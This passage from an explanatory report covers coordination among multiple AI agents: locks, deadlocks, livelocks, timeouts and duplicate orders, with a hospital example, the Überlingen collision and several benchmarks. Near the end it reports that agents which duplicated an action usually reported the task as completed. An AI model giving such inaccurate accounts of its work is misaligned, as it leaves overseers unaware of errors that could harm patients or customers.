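The last row is relevant to the objection about information. When each parallel agent received its partner's exact request and an instruction to solve both together, Claude Opus 4.8 did almost as well as a single agent. The single agent's advantage therefore seems to be mostly that it knows both requests. But the agents that only exchanged messages succeeded in just 20 percent of contradictory tasks, even though they could have told each other their requests. On the same tasks, the pair given both requests used 2.7 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model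 reads and writes) as the single agent, with tokens weighted by price.

Mediratta and colleagues also checked whether each agent's part worked by itself. In 58 percent of the parallel failures on contradictory tasks, both parts passed their own tests but no combination of them passed the joint tests. Nearly all of these failures produced a merge conflict. In 53 percent of the parallel failures on complementary tasks, the patches merged without a conflict, but the two parts had a mismatched name, interface or data shape.

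Results outside programming are also modest. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that operate computers, Claude Opus 5 passed 25.2 percent of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 24.5 percent. Their average scores were above 60 percent, so many failed runs got a good part of the task right. But pass rates don't distinguish failures caused by poor coordination from those caused by ordinary task difficulty.

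Stanford HAI reports that the CooperBench researchers expect training, not better prompts, to solve the problem. There is some early evidence that training can improve cooperation. *CoRe-Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train an agent that writes plans for other coding agents. Its measure of the benefit from collaboration rose steadily during training for three small models. But planning for agents that work later is easier to organise than having agents edit the same code at the same time, and the result doesn't show that such training would close the gap in CooperBench.

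### Changes that work alone and fail together

Ordinary software gives no warning of conflicts over meaning. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes an example with a shop's prices. One agent speeds up the program by adding a cache, a temporary store of prices that customers have already looked up. It also changes the existing update function so that every new price deletes the old one from the cache. Meanwhile, a second agent adds a function that updates many prices at once and writes them directly to the database. The two changes merge cleanly, but the second agent's function leaves old prices in the cache. If a customer looks up a price of 100 and the shop then uses that function to lower it to 80, the next customer still sees 100.

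Xia and colleagues measure this interference by running the same tests on each patch alone and on the combination. If F_A and F_B are the sets of tests that fail with patch A alone and patch B alone, and F_AB is the set that fails with both, the measure is

Δ = |F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|

Δ is the number of tests that fail only when both patches are applied. If two tests fail with patch A alone, none fail with patch B alone, and those two plus three others fail with both, then Δ is 3.

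The results depended heavily on where the tasks came from. In one set of runs, a scripted patch changed the behavior of real functions from Django, a widely used web framework, while GPT-5.5 wrote code that used them. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received an accurate message about the finished change, 89 of the 108 runs recovered. But in 834 runs on pairs of real Django changes that reviewers had accepted, only one showed any interference.

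Designers can't use either rate to predict how often such conflicts will occur. The researchers built the cases in the first set to break, and human developers had probably removed most problems from the second during review. The 82 percent recovery rate also comes from favourable conditions, because the message described a finished change completely and correctly. An agent that is still working may not yet have determined what it will change.

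Xia and colleagues initially mistook faults in some individual patches for conflicts. They ran only one task's tests on each separate patch but both tasks' tests on the combination, so these faults appeared only in the combined test. A hospital that investigates errors between its agents could make the same mistake unless it tests each agent's output alone against the full set of rules.

### Locks, version checks and ownership

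A lock lets only one party at a time change a record. The dose-checking agent requests the lock on the blood thinner's entry, reads the current contents, makes its change, saves and releases the lock. The compiling agent waits until then and reads the updated entry before it starts. This prevents the lost update described above, provided that every agent uses the lock and reads the entry only after obtaining it. However, locks slow the work because agents have to wait for each other, and they can cause a deadlock if two agents each hold the lock on one entry and wait for the lock on the other's.

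The sequential arrangement in ParallACT works like a lock on the whole program. It raised Claude Opus 4.8's success on contradictory tasks from 16 to 54 percent while using about the same number of tokens. It would be impractical for hundreds of agents, each waiting for all the others. Taking turns also doesn't stop agents from undoing earlier work. On contradictory tasks, the second agent overwrote the first agent's work in 23 percent of handoffs. Overwriting rose from 15 to 30 percent of handoffs when agents could see the history of earlier edits. In the transcripts, agents often seemed to compare those edits with their own request and treat them as failed attempts to fulfill it. Including the reason for each edit in the history might prevent this, but the experiment didn't test that.

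A version check lets agents work without waiting. Each entry has a version number, say 7. An agent reads version 7, prepares its change and asks the software to save it only if the entry is still at version 7. If somebody has already saved version 8, the software rejects the change, and the agent must read the new version and try again. The software must compare and save in one indivisible step, because otherwise another change could be saved between the two.

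Version checks suit work where conflicts are rare, because an agent has already done the work by the time the check rejects its change. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) shows the limits of detecting conflicts late. Agents without coordination succeeded in one of nine scripted scenarios. A system that warned agents of conflicts succeeded in four, and a planner that scheduled the work in advance succeeded in all nine. When agents worked simultaneously, the warning arrived after the edit. The planner avoided every conflict even with 32 agents rewriting one file, but the scenarios were scripted, and with real agents a planner has to predict correctly which files each will need.

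Under single ownership, only one party may change a given record, and everyone else sends requests to the owner. Some successful pairs of agents in CooperBench came up with a version of this by giving each agent its own range of lines in a file. The boundaries had to be specific, and agreements on who does what worked best when both agents confirmed them.

| Mechanism | Conflict over a resource | Conflict over meaning | Conflict over authority |
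|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | Prevents simultaneous edits to the locked record | Helps only if the lock covers everything that depends on the change, and the next agent rereads it | No effect |
| Version check | Refuses a save based on an old version | Helps only if it also checks the records the agent relied on | No effect |
| Single ownership | Prevents edits by anyone but the owner | Helps if one owner controls all the parts that depend on each other | Prevents it if the owner also has the final decision |

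In the price example, the two agents changed different functions, so a lock on each function would not have helped. Having one owner for everything that changes prices probably would have helped, because that owner would know about the cache. On the ward, a version check on the blood thinner's entry won't detect that a new kidney result has arrived. The software should also check that the kidney result the agent used is still the latest.

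People can easily confuse the right to edit with the right to decide. A lock can ensure that the agent's hold and the doctor's order reach the chart one after the other, but the nurse will still find two opposite instructions and need a rule about which one takes precedence.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels. The collision, near Überlingen on Lake Constance in southern Germany, killed all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Zurich air traffic control was handling both, at about 36,000 feet. Each also had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The official investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructed the final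 minute from flight recorders, radio recordings and radar.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev starts down. TCAS instructs it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb. The captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
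| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to increase its climb |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds between the first TCAS instruction to climb and the collision. Within three seconds, the pilots noticed that it contradicted the controller's order to descend, but they had to decide which to obey while the aircraft was already descending. The controller repeated his order 16 seconds before the Boeing's crew reported their own descent. At that point, neither crew had told him that TCAS had issued instructions.

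The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Either instruction would probably have worked alone. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. Without TCAS, if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

The BFU named two immediate causes. Air traffic control noticed too late that the aircraft were getting too close, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS instruction. It also found systemic causes. The TCAS rules from international and national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working alone during quiet periods at night while the other rested.

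Albright (2012), in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, describes an earlier warning, a near-collision in January 2001 between two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people. It happened after a trainee controller's order contradicted TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. According to Albright, pilots under American rules were already supposed to follow TCAS in such a case, while ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, had no rule for it.

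*Investigation Report May 2004*, a forum post that reproduces part of the BFU's analysis, gives the investigators' conclusion that only one procedure can be permitted, in which the crew follows TCAS without delay and then tells the controller. Pausing to check with the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid a collision. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a popular account, reports that ICAO changed its rules in November 2003 so that a TCAS instruction takes precedence over a controller's.

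A clear rule works only if people follow it under pressure. Squawk7777 (2013), another forum post, quotes the Swiss investigators' findings on a near-collision close to Bern in June 2011. One crew initially followed TCAS, then obeyed air traffic control instead. The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

TCAS should take priority over a person's instructions because it has a narrow task, measures the other aircraft directly and issues matching instructions to both crews, who have only seconds to act. The dose-checking agent works from a chart that may be out of date, while the pharmacist has minutes to decide and may know about a nosebleed that nobody has recorded. Her decision should therefore override the agent's, and the hospital has to tell the nurse this before the two disagree.

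## When do agents deadlock, and what prevents it?

Agents deadlock when each holds something another needs and none will release it first. Suppose a dose-checking agent has cleared eight of nine medicines and asks a pharmacist to decide on the last, a blood thinner. The agent's instructions tell it to send its report only when all nine entries are settled, but the pharmacist wants to read the report before she decides anything. Both are behaving sensibly, but without a time limit they will wait for each other until somebody notices.

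### The four conditions

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks* (1971), surveyed the problem when computers had only recently begun to run many jobs at once. They listed four conditions that all hold in a deadlock. Their examples were mostly disks and files, but they noted that machines, tools and people can be the contested resources too. On the ward, the conditions look like this:

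- **Mutual exclusion.** Only one party at a time can have the resource. Only the pharmacist may approve the dose, and only the dose-checking agent can produce the report.
- **Hold and wait.** Each party keeps what it has while it waits for more. The agent keeps back eight finished results, and the pharmacist keeps back her decision.
- **No preemption.** Nobody can take a resource from its holder. No other program can pull the unfinished report out of the agent, and hospital rules don't let anyone else make the pharmacist's decision.
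- **Circular wait.** The chain of waiting parties leads back to its start.

Coffman and colleagues illustrate this with cars driving around a square. Each car occupies a piece of road and can't leave it until the car ahead moves. Once the queue on each side reaches the next corner, no car can move. Robotaxis can block one another in much the same way, as a later section describes.

Removing any one condition prevents the deadlock. The ward should keep mutual exclusion, because the hospital wants exactly one party to have authority over the dose. Hold and wait is much easier to remove. If the agent sends its eight results and the open question together at 19:00, the pharmacist has what she needs. This works because a party that releases what it holds before asking for more can't block anybody else, as the UC Davis course handout *Four Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Deadlock* explains.

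### Finding the cycle

A wait-for graph has a point for every party and an arrow from each waiting party to the one it is waiting for. In the hospital case, one arrow runs from the dose-checking agent to the pharmacist and another runs back. These two arrows form a cycle, which is the deadlock.

The compiling agent is waiting for the dose check, and the nurse is waiting for the pharmacist's decision. Their arrows lead into the cycle but aren't part of it. Both are still stuck, so a deadlock between two parties stops all four. Restarting the compiling agent wouldn't help, because the deadlock has to be fixed between the dose-checking agent and the pharmacist.

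A short program can find such cycles. It starts at one point, follows the arrows and records its path. If it reaches a point already on that path, it has found a cycle. Otherwise it goes back and follows the remaining arrows, then repeats the search from the remaining points.

A cycle proves a deadlock only if each resource is unique. Suppose two pharmacists are on duty and either may approve the dose. The first is waiting for the agent's report, and the second is busy on another ward but isn't waiting for anyone. The graph has a cycle through the first pharmacist, but the second will soon be free to decide. Coffman and colleagues describe a different test for such cases. A program looks for a party whose requests can be met with the free resources, assumes that this party finishes and returns everything it holds, and repeats the search until it finds no more. Any remaining parties are deadlocked.

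*SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses cycle detection to find deadlocks in teams of video game agents. A language model writes the action chains for all the agents in one go. A chain can include steps that wait for another agent to reach a milestone or for something in the game to reach a certain state. At every frame, a program searches the waits between agents for a cycle, and if it finds one, the language model writes a new plan. The search doesn't include waits for something in the game, so it misses an agent that is waiting for an event that will never happen. Two other safeguards can catch it. A small trained model keeps checking whether the rest of the plan still fits the state of the game and triggers a new plan if it doesn't, and every task has a time limit.

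A cycle search on the ward would have a similar gap. The agent's request gives the hospital's software a record that the agent is waiting. The pharmacist is waiting too, but she hasn't told anyone that she decided to read the report first. With one of the two arrows missing, the search finds no cycle. The request form could offer her a reply such as "I need the full report before I can decide", which would record the second arrow and tell the agent how to end the deadlock.

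### Why a livelock escapes the search

In a livelock, agents keep acting but never finish, so there is no cycle of waiting agents to detect. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent must set x to half of y, and another must set y to half of x. Each agent corrects its own number whenever it learns that the other has changed. If both numbers start at 8, the first agent sets x to 4, the second sets y to 2, the first changes x to 1, the second changes y to 0.5, and so on without end. If the first agent had finished before the second started, x would have ended at 4 and y at 2.

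The same thing happens when a medicines list passes back and forth between the compiling agent and the dose-checking agent because the patient's weight is missing. One agent is always waiting while the other works, so the arrow between them keeps changing direction, but the graph never contains arrows in both directions at once.

A monitor therefore has to look for missing progress instead. Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir, in *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning* (2026), used a counter for this. If s is the count after a round, then

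s = 0 if the round made progress, and s = previous s + 1 if it did not.

When s reaches a set limit, the program stops the run. Osama and colleagues tested this on a logic puzzle about who lives in which of four houses. Three specialist agents each had some of the clues, and a language model acting as planner chose which to question next. When the specialists were logic programs, this limit stopped the run after 31 rounds, only 5 of which had made progress. The specialists' answers were all valid, but the planner kept asking similar questions. The experiment used one puzzle and few runs, so it shows how such a detector works but doesn't measure how often planners stall.

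The limit is hard to choose. In another run, with language models as the specialists, the planner needed 48 rounds, 35 of which made no progress, so a strict limit would have stopped it before it solved the puzzle. The definition of progress also matters. Osama and colleagues counted any change to the shared record, which is reasonable in a puzzle where agents only rule out possibilities. In the example with x and y, every round changes a number, so the same counter would reset each time and never stop the loop. On the ward, the number of medicines with a final decision would be a better measure, since resending the same list doesn't increase it.

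### Three ways to prevent a deadlock

Coffman and colleagues describe three rules, which they credit to an earlier author, Havender. Each one removes a different condition.

Under the first rule, a party requests everything it needs at once and starts only when it has everything. This removes hold and wait but leaves some resources unused for long periods. The rule also suits language-model agents badly, because they often discover what they need while they work. The dose-checking agent can't reserve the pharmacist's time at 18:00 if it doesn't find the exception until 18:50.

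The second rule makes a party release what it holds if it can't get the next thing it needs. The party loses little if it can save its work and resume later, but if it is halfway through a change, it may have to start again.

The third rule is that the entries in the chart are numbered and every agent must lock them in increasing order. Suppose two agents each need both the blood thinner, entry 3, and the kidney results, entry 7. Without the rule, one agent can lock entry 3 and wait for entry 7 while the other holds entry 7 and waits for entry 3. The rule makes the second agent lock entry 3 first. If entry 3 is taken, the second agent waits without holding either entry, so the first agent can lock entry 7 and finish.

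The same reasoning covers any number of agents. Suppose there were a cycle in which the first agent holds entry r₁ and waits for r₂, the second holds r₂ and waits for r₃, and so on until the last agent, which holds rₙ and waits for r₁. Since every agent waits only for an entry with a higher number than those it holds, this would require

r₁ < r₂ < … < rₙ < r₁,

and no number can be smaller than itself. So the cycle can't exist, provided that every agent keeps to the order.

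The banker's algorithm is a more flexible method. Every task declares its maximum needs in advance, and the system grants a request only if all tasks could still finish afterwards. Course notes from the University of Virginia report no known use of it in modern software. Fixed rules are far more common, and where they don't suffice, operating systems tend to detect the deadlock, stop one of the tasks and restart it.

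### Locks and language-model agents

Stopping and restarting is much more wasteful when the task is a language-model agent. Lyu and colleagues ran pairs of agents on ten workloads in office software and computer operations, ten times each, with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each agent needed a read lock on everything it read and a write lock on everything it changed, and it held its locks until it finished. Several agents can share a read lock, but a write lock excludes all other agents. The pairs averaged 0.81 deadlocks per run. They finished only 1.04 times as fast as the same agents working one after the other, so locking removed nearly all the benefit of working in parallel.

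In one of their cases, the first agent had to repair three services that were running a faulty version of their software, and the second had to make a trial copy of one of these services. Both began by reading widely, which gave them read locks on much of the system. The second agent then tried to add its copy to the list of services, but the first had a read lock on that list. The first tried to repair a service on which the second had a read lock. After about 16 seconds, each was waiting for the other. The detector stopped the second agent, undid its work and made it start again. The two tasks took 53.1 seconds in total, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents took turns. Without any locks they took 31.8 seconds, but the trial copy had the faulty version.

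Lyu and colleagues built the pairs to conflict, so 0.81 is not a rate to expect in ordinary work. But the cause they identify is general. Agents read far more than they change, and they hold their locks through minutes of reasoning.

Their own system, CoAgent, replaces the locks with a ranking of agents that is fixed at the start. If a higher-priority agent changes something that a lower-priority one has already read, the lower-priority agent receives a notice and repairs the work that depended on the old value. Notices never travel the other way, so the agents can't end up in a cycle. This also ends the livelock with x and y, because the first agent sets x once and gets no further notices about y. The repair case took 32.8 seconds and ended correctly, and over all ten workloads the pairs worked 1.4 times as fast as agents taking turns.

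CoAgent needs agents to recognise when a notice matters and most actions to be reversible, conditions that a hospital may not be able to meet. In 5 of 100 runs, the agent wrongly decided that a notice didn't matter. Before an irreversible action, such as sending an email or making a payment, CoAgent makes the agent wait until all agents with higher priority have finished. Giving a patient a blood thinner is also irreversible, so the same wait would apply.

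### The dining philosophers

In CoAgent's tests the software took the locks, so the agents had little control over whether they deadlocked. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested what happens when language models decide for themselves when to take a shared resource. It used the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on the same side, each holds one fork while waiting for a neighbour's, so nobody eats.

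In the benchmark, copies of one model play all the philosophers. At each step, a philosopher sees only its own state and whether its two forks are free. It can take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it holds or wait. After a meal, the philosopher puts both forks back and is hungry again. In the simultaneous version, all five choose at the same moment, and in the sequential version, they choose one after another and see the result of earlier choices. A run lasts up to 30 steps, and each condition had 20 or 30 runs.

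These are the deadlock rates in the revised version of the paper, for groups that couldn't exchange messages, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

| Player | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
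| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |

Four of the five models deadlocked clearly more often than players who chose at random. The intervals for GPT-5.2 and random play overlap too much to tell from 20 or 30 runs whether their deadlock rates differ.

Random players have an advantage here because they rarely all do the same thing, whereas copies of one model often do. In one run with three copies of GPT-5.2, every philosopher reasoned that a consistent order would help, so each took its right fork first and they deadlocked immediately. A consistent order prevents deadlock if it ranks the forks themselves. "Right first" doesn't rank the forks, because every fork is on one philosopher's right and another's left.

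### Do the models fail, or the rules they play by?

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, had the subtitle *Large Language Models Struggle with Simultaneous Coordination*. It reported that messages didn't reliably help, and that GPT-5.2's deadlock rate even rose from 25 to 65 percent when the philosophers could write to their neighbours. The revised version puts more weight on the protocol, meaning the rules for when agents speak and act. The main evidence is a set of runs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash played the simultaneous game under different conditions:

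| Change to the game | Deadlock | 95% interval | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5 | 0.146 |
| Instructions without the goal of coordinating | 100.0% | 83.9–100.0 | 0.000 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85.0% | 64.0–94.8 | 0.146 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% | 70.3–94.7 | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0.0% | 0.0–16.1 | 0.557 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours' moves | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6 | 0.585 |
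| Advice to wait a turn or two at times | 0.0% | 0.0–16.1 | 0.275 |
| A fixed order for taking forks | 0.0% | 0.0–16.1 | 0.733 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10.0% | 3.5–25.6 | 1.111 |

Timing probably explains the difference between one and three rounds of messages more than quantity does. With one round, a philosopher sends its message together with its action, so its neighbours read "I will take my left fork" after they have already acted. With three rounds, all the messages come before anyone acts, so the philosophers can still change their plans. Likewise, an agent that announces a change to the chart while making it gives the others no chance to react first.

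So the same model can always deadlock or never deadlock, depending on the protocol and the instructions. This supports the revised reading, but the choice of model still matters. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the same game under the same rules, and their intervals of 11.2–46.9 and 74.4–96.5 percent don't overlap. The protocol and instructions were also varied for only one model. For a designer, though, changing the protocol is usually quicker than waiting for a model that coordinates well without one.

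Three of the changes each ended with no deadlocks in 20 runs, which is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16 percent. These runs are the only evidence that message rounds and the advice to wait prevent deadlocks. The fixed order has also been proven to prevent them, as long as the models follow it.

### The ordering rule, fork by fork

Hasan and BusiReddyGari numbered the philosophers from 0 to 4. Even numbers had to take the right fork first and odd numbers the left. Nobody could take a second fork before the first, and a philosopher whose first fork was taken had to wait. Call the fork between philosophers 0 and 1 A, the next one B, and so on around the table to E, which lies between 4 and 0. The rule then gives this order:

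| Philosopher | First fork | Second fork | Meals in 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | E | 6 |
| 1 | A | B | 0 |
| 2 | C | B | 10 |
| 3 | C | D | 0 |
| 4 | E | D | 6 |

Philosophers 0 and 1 both reach for fork A first, so one of them gets it and the other waits without a fork. Deadlock can't occur, because it requires all five philosophers to hold a fork. The rule amounts to putting the forks in the order A, C, E, B, D and having every philosopher take the earlier of its two forks first.

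The last column comes from working through the rule by hand. When two philosophers reach for the same fork, the benchmark gives it to the one with the lower number, so philosopher 1 always loses fork A to philosopher 0, and philosopher 3 always loses fork C to philosopher 2. The total of 22 meals matches the reported 0.733 meals per step, and the distribution matches the reported fairness score of 0.409, where 1 means equal shares. The rule that produced the most meals of any five-philosopher condition therefore seems to have left two philosophers with none.

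Programmers call it starvation when one party waits forever while the others carry on. Because the others are making progress, neither a cycle search nor a counter for the whole group will reveal it. A hospital that always lets the intensive-care agent lock an entry first could starve the general ward's agent. Serving requests for each entry in order of arrival prevents this, and the hospital can still keep a fixed order for locking the entries.

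### What the deadlock rate counts

DPBench records a deadlock as soon as every philosopher is hungry and holds exactly one fork, and the run ends there. But the philosophers are allowed to release a fork at any time. In Coffman and colleagues' terms, the benchmark detects a circular wait and assumes that everyone will go on holding. For random players this assumption is clearly wrong. If they choose each of the four actions equally often, the chance that at least one of the five releases its fork at the next step is

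1 − (3/4)⁵ ≈ 76%.

Most of the random groups counted as deadlocked would soon have been free again. Language models might stay deadlocked longer, or they might all release their forks together and then all take the fork on the same side again, which would be a livelock. Letting each run continue for a few more steps would show which happens.

The rate also includes runs that reached the step limit. This matters most for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 60.0 percent rate in the sequential game is surprising because players who can see each other's moves should find it easier to avoid a deadlock. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the result to waiting. Claude chose to wait in about 36 percent of its actions, compared with about 11 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They don't regard this as weaker reasoning and think a prompt discouraging waiting would probably reduce it.

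A philosopher who waits next to two free forks is idle, and an ordering rule wouldn't help. A deadlocked philosopher can't eat until another philosopher puts down a fork. These failures need different fixes, so they should be counted separately, as SyncPlan does by recording deadlock and timeout as different outcomes.

### Does a larger group deadlock less?

With ten philosophers instead of five, Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate fell from 90.0 to 10.0 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 76.7 to 16.7 percent. The rate for random players also fell, from roughly 60 percent with three philosophers to 13.3 percent with five and zero with ten. Random players don't coordinate at any group size, so at least part of the drop must come from the larger table rather than from better coordination.

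Philosophers around a table share forks only with their two neighbours, so the only possible cycle runs through the whole group. Ten philosophers deadlock only if they all hold a fork on the same side at once. If even one doesn't, somebody can eat. Suppose each philosopher independently reaches for the left fork 60 percent of the time. Five philosophers then all choose the same side in 8.8 percent of attempts, but ten do so in only 0.6 percent. Over 25 attempts, the chance of this happening at least once is 90 percent for five philosophers and 14 percent for ten. These numbers are invented, and real models don't choose independently, but the example shows that the layout alone could produce a fall as large as Gemini's.

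On a ward, several agents may need the same two entries in one patient's chart, and any two of them can then deadlock without the others. Five agents form 10 pairs and ten form 45, so a larger group would probably deadlock more often. DPBench tested agents in a ring, not in this layout, and no replication with later models appears to have been published. Until one is, the benchmark is better evidence for fixing an order in advance than for any particular deadlock rate.

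## What does a timeout prove, and how long should it be?

A timeout proves only that no answer arrived within the set time. It ends a wait that might otherwise go on forever, but it doesn't show why the answer is missing. Suppose the dose-checking agent asks the duty pharmacist about the blood thinner at 19:00 and has heard nothing by 19:20. Her pager may be broken, she may be at another bedside, or the network may have lost the reply she sent at 19:12. The agent can't tell which from the silence alone. If the pager is broken, somebody else should decide. If she is busy, a few more minutes might be enough. If she has already answered, the agent should find her decision before anyone makes another.

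Kleppmann (2016), in an essay on locks shared between computers, calls timeouts "just a guess that something is wrong".

### Why silence is ambiguous

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) shows that this ambiguity can prevent programs from reaching agreement. The programs must agree on a yes or a no, such as whether to enter a change in a database or discard it. The network delivers every message correctly, and at most one program stops. But nothing limits how long a message takes or how slowly a program runs, the programs have no synchronised clocks, and no signal announces that one has stopped. Under these assumptions, no deterministic procedure can guarantee both that the programs never make contradictory decisions and that they eventually decide.

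Fischer and colleagues first assume that the programs' starting votes always settle the outcome. Some sets of votes lead to yes and others to no, so changing one program's vote at a time must at some point flip the outcome. The sets just before and after the flip differ in only one program's vote. If that program stays silent, the others can't tell the two cases apart, so they must decide the same way in both. This contradicts the assumption, so at least one starting position leaves the outcome open. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any open position, the network can deliver the next waiting message at a moment that still leaves the outcome open. Repeating this keeps the programs undecided forever, although every message eventually arrives.

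The result shows that an unlucky series of delays can prevent agreement, though agreement is still possible in practice. The three authors conclude that designers need realistic assumptions about timing or weaker demands, such as a decision with probability 1. If a system has known upper limits on message delays, pauses and clock errors, a timeout longer than all of them together proves a failure. Kleppmann notes that guaranteed limits on pauses are typical only of systems such as car airbags. Neither an ordinary hospital network nor a pharmacist is guaranteed to respond within a fixed time.

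### Suspicions that can be withdrawn

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), allow timeouts to be wrong. Each program keeps a list of others that it suspects of having stopped, and can remove a name later. Programs can still reach agreement if a majority keep running and the lists meet two conditions. Completeness means that for each program that has stopped, at least one running program eventually suspects it permanently. Accuracy means that, after some point, at least one running program is not suspected by any other running program.

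In a typical implementation, every program regularly sends the others a message to show that it is still running. If a message doesn't arrive before the timeout, the receiver suspects that the sender has failed. If the message arrives later, the receiver withdraws the suspicion and lengthens the timeout for that sender. In many real systems, the timeouts eventually become long enough to work, at least for a while. If they don't, the programs may never reach a decision, but they will not reach conflicting ones.

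The ward needs the same protection. Wrongly suspecting that the pharmacist is unreachable may waste time, but it must not be enough to change a dose. The ward can't keep lengthening its timeouts, though, because the patient's next dose is due at 20:00.

*On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) measures how long a detector takes to notice a real failure, how often it wrongly suspects a working party and how long each mistake lasts. A single accuracy figure can hide differences in how often detectors make mistakes. One detector might make a four-minute mistake every 16 minutes and another a one-minute mistake every four minutes. Both are right 75 percent of the time, but if every suspicion pages a second pharmacist, the detector with the shorter mistakes causes four times as many calls.

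Timeouts based on silence are hard to set for language models because some produce no output while they reason. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), on the software that runs a model as an agent, warns that a single limit on silence will wrongly trigger on such models. It instead sets separate limits for the first output and for later gaps, allows slow models more time, and accepts small "still alive" signals in between. But the software may then wait three to five minutes before it reconnects a silent connection. The signals also don't show whether the system is doing useful work or is in a livelock.

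### A double medicine order

A timeout that is too short abandons work still under way, and a retry may then perform the same action twice. In an invented example, a pharmacist has approved a lower dose of a blood thinner, and an agent sends the order to the hospital's medication system.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:15:00 | The agent orders one reduced dose for 20:00 |
| 19:15:30 | The agent has no confirmation, and its request times out |
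| 19:15:40 | The agent checks the chart and finds no order |
| 19:15:45 | The agent sends the order again, and the system confirms it |
| 19:16:30 | The original order, delayed in a queue, also reaches the chart |

At 20:00 the nurse finds two valid orders. If she gives both, the patient may receive more than the limit that prompted the question.

The agent checked before it sent the order again, as current models usually do. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and support tickets. When a service had carried out the request and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs. When the request was still under way and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, they duplicated it in 56 percent. That rate ranged from 25 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 72 percent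 for Grok 4.7.

Li created the timeouts deliberately, so the percentages don't measure how often agents in real use time out or duplicate an action. But in 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, which suggests that people may not hear about duplicates.

Checking can't fully solve the problem. Li proves this by comparing two cases that look identical to the agent. In one, the original order is lost, and in the other it will arrive after a long delay. To finish the task in the first case, the agent must eventually resend the order. If the delay in the second case is long enough, the agent will have seen exactly the same things by then, so it will resend the order there too.

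Being able to look up past actions can even lead to more duplicates. When a service offered no such lookup, the strongest models usually asked the simulated human operator and duplicated 13 percent of actions. They duplicated about 30 percent when they could look up past actions and relied on what they saw.

Waiting before checking works if the delay has a known limit. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds and software made agents wait 60 seconds before checking, the action happened exactly once in 43 percent of runs. With a 120-second wait, it happened exactly once in 99 percent. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, an hour's wait produced exactly one action in only 84 percent of runs.

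### Requests that are safe to repeat

A better solution is to give each intended action its own number, which programmers call an idempotency key. The receiving system carries out the action when the number first arrives. If the same number arrives again, the system returns the original result without repeating the action. Each number must belong to one particular dose, such as tonight's at 20:00, because tomorrow's dose is a new action.

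The following table shows how many orders reach the chart after a timeout, depending on what the agent does and what happened to the original order. It adapts a scoring scheme from *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026).

| Agent's next step | Original never arrived | Original still in the queue | Original entered, but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends again with the same number | 1 | 1 | 1 |
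| Sends again with a new number | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Doesn't send again | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified if the number makes it safe, or if reliable evidence shows that the original request has ended without effect and can't take effect later. An agent that retries with a new number without such evidence has made a mistake, even if only one order reaches the chart.

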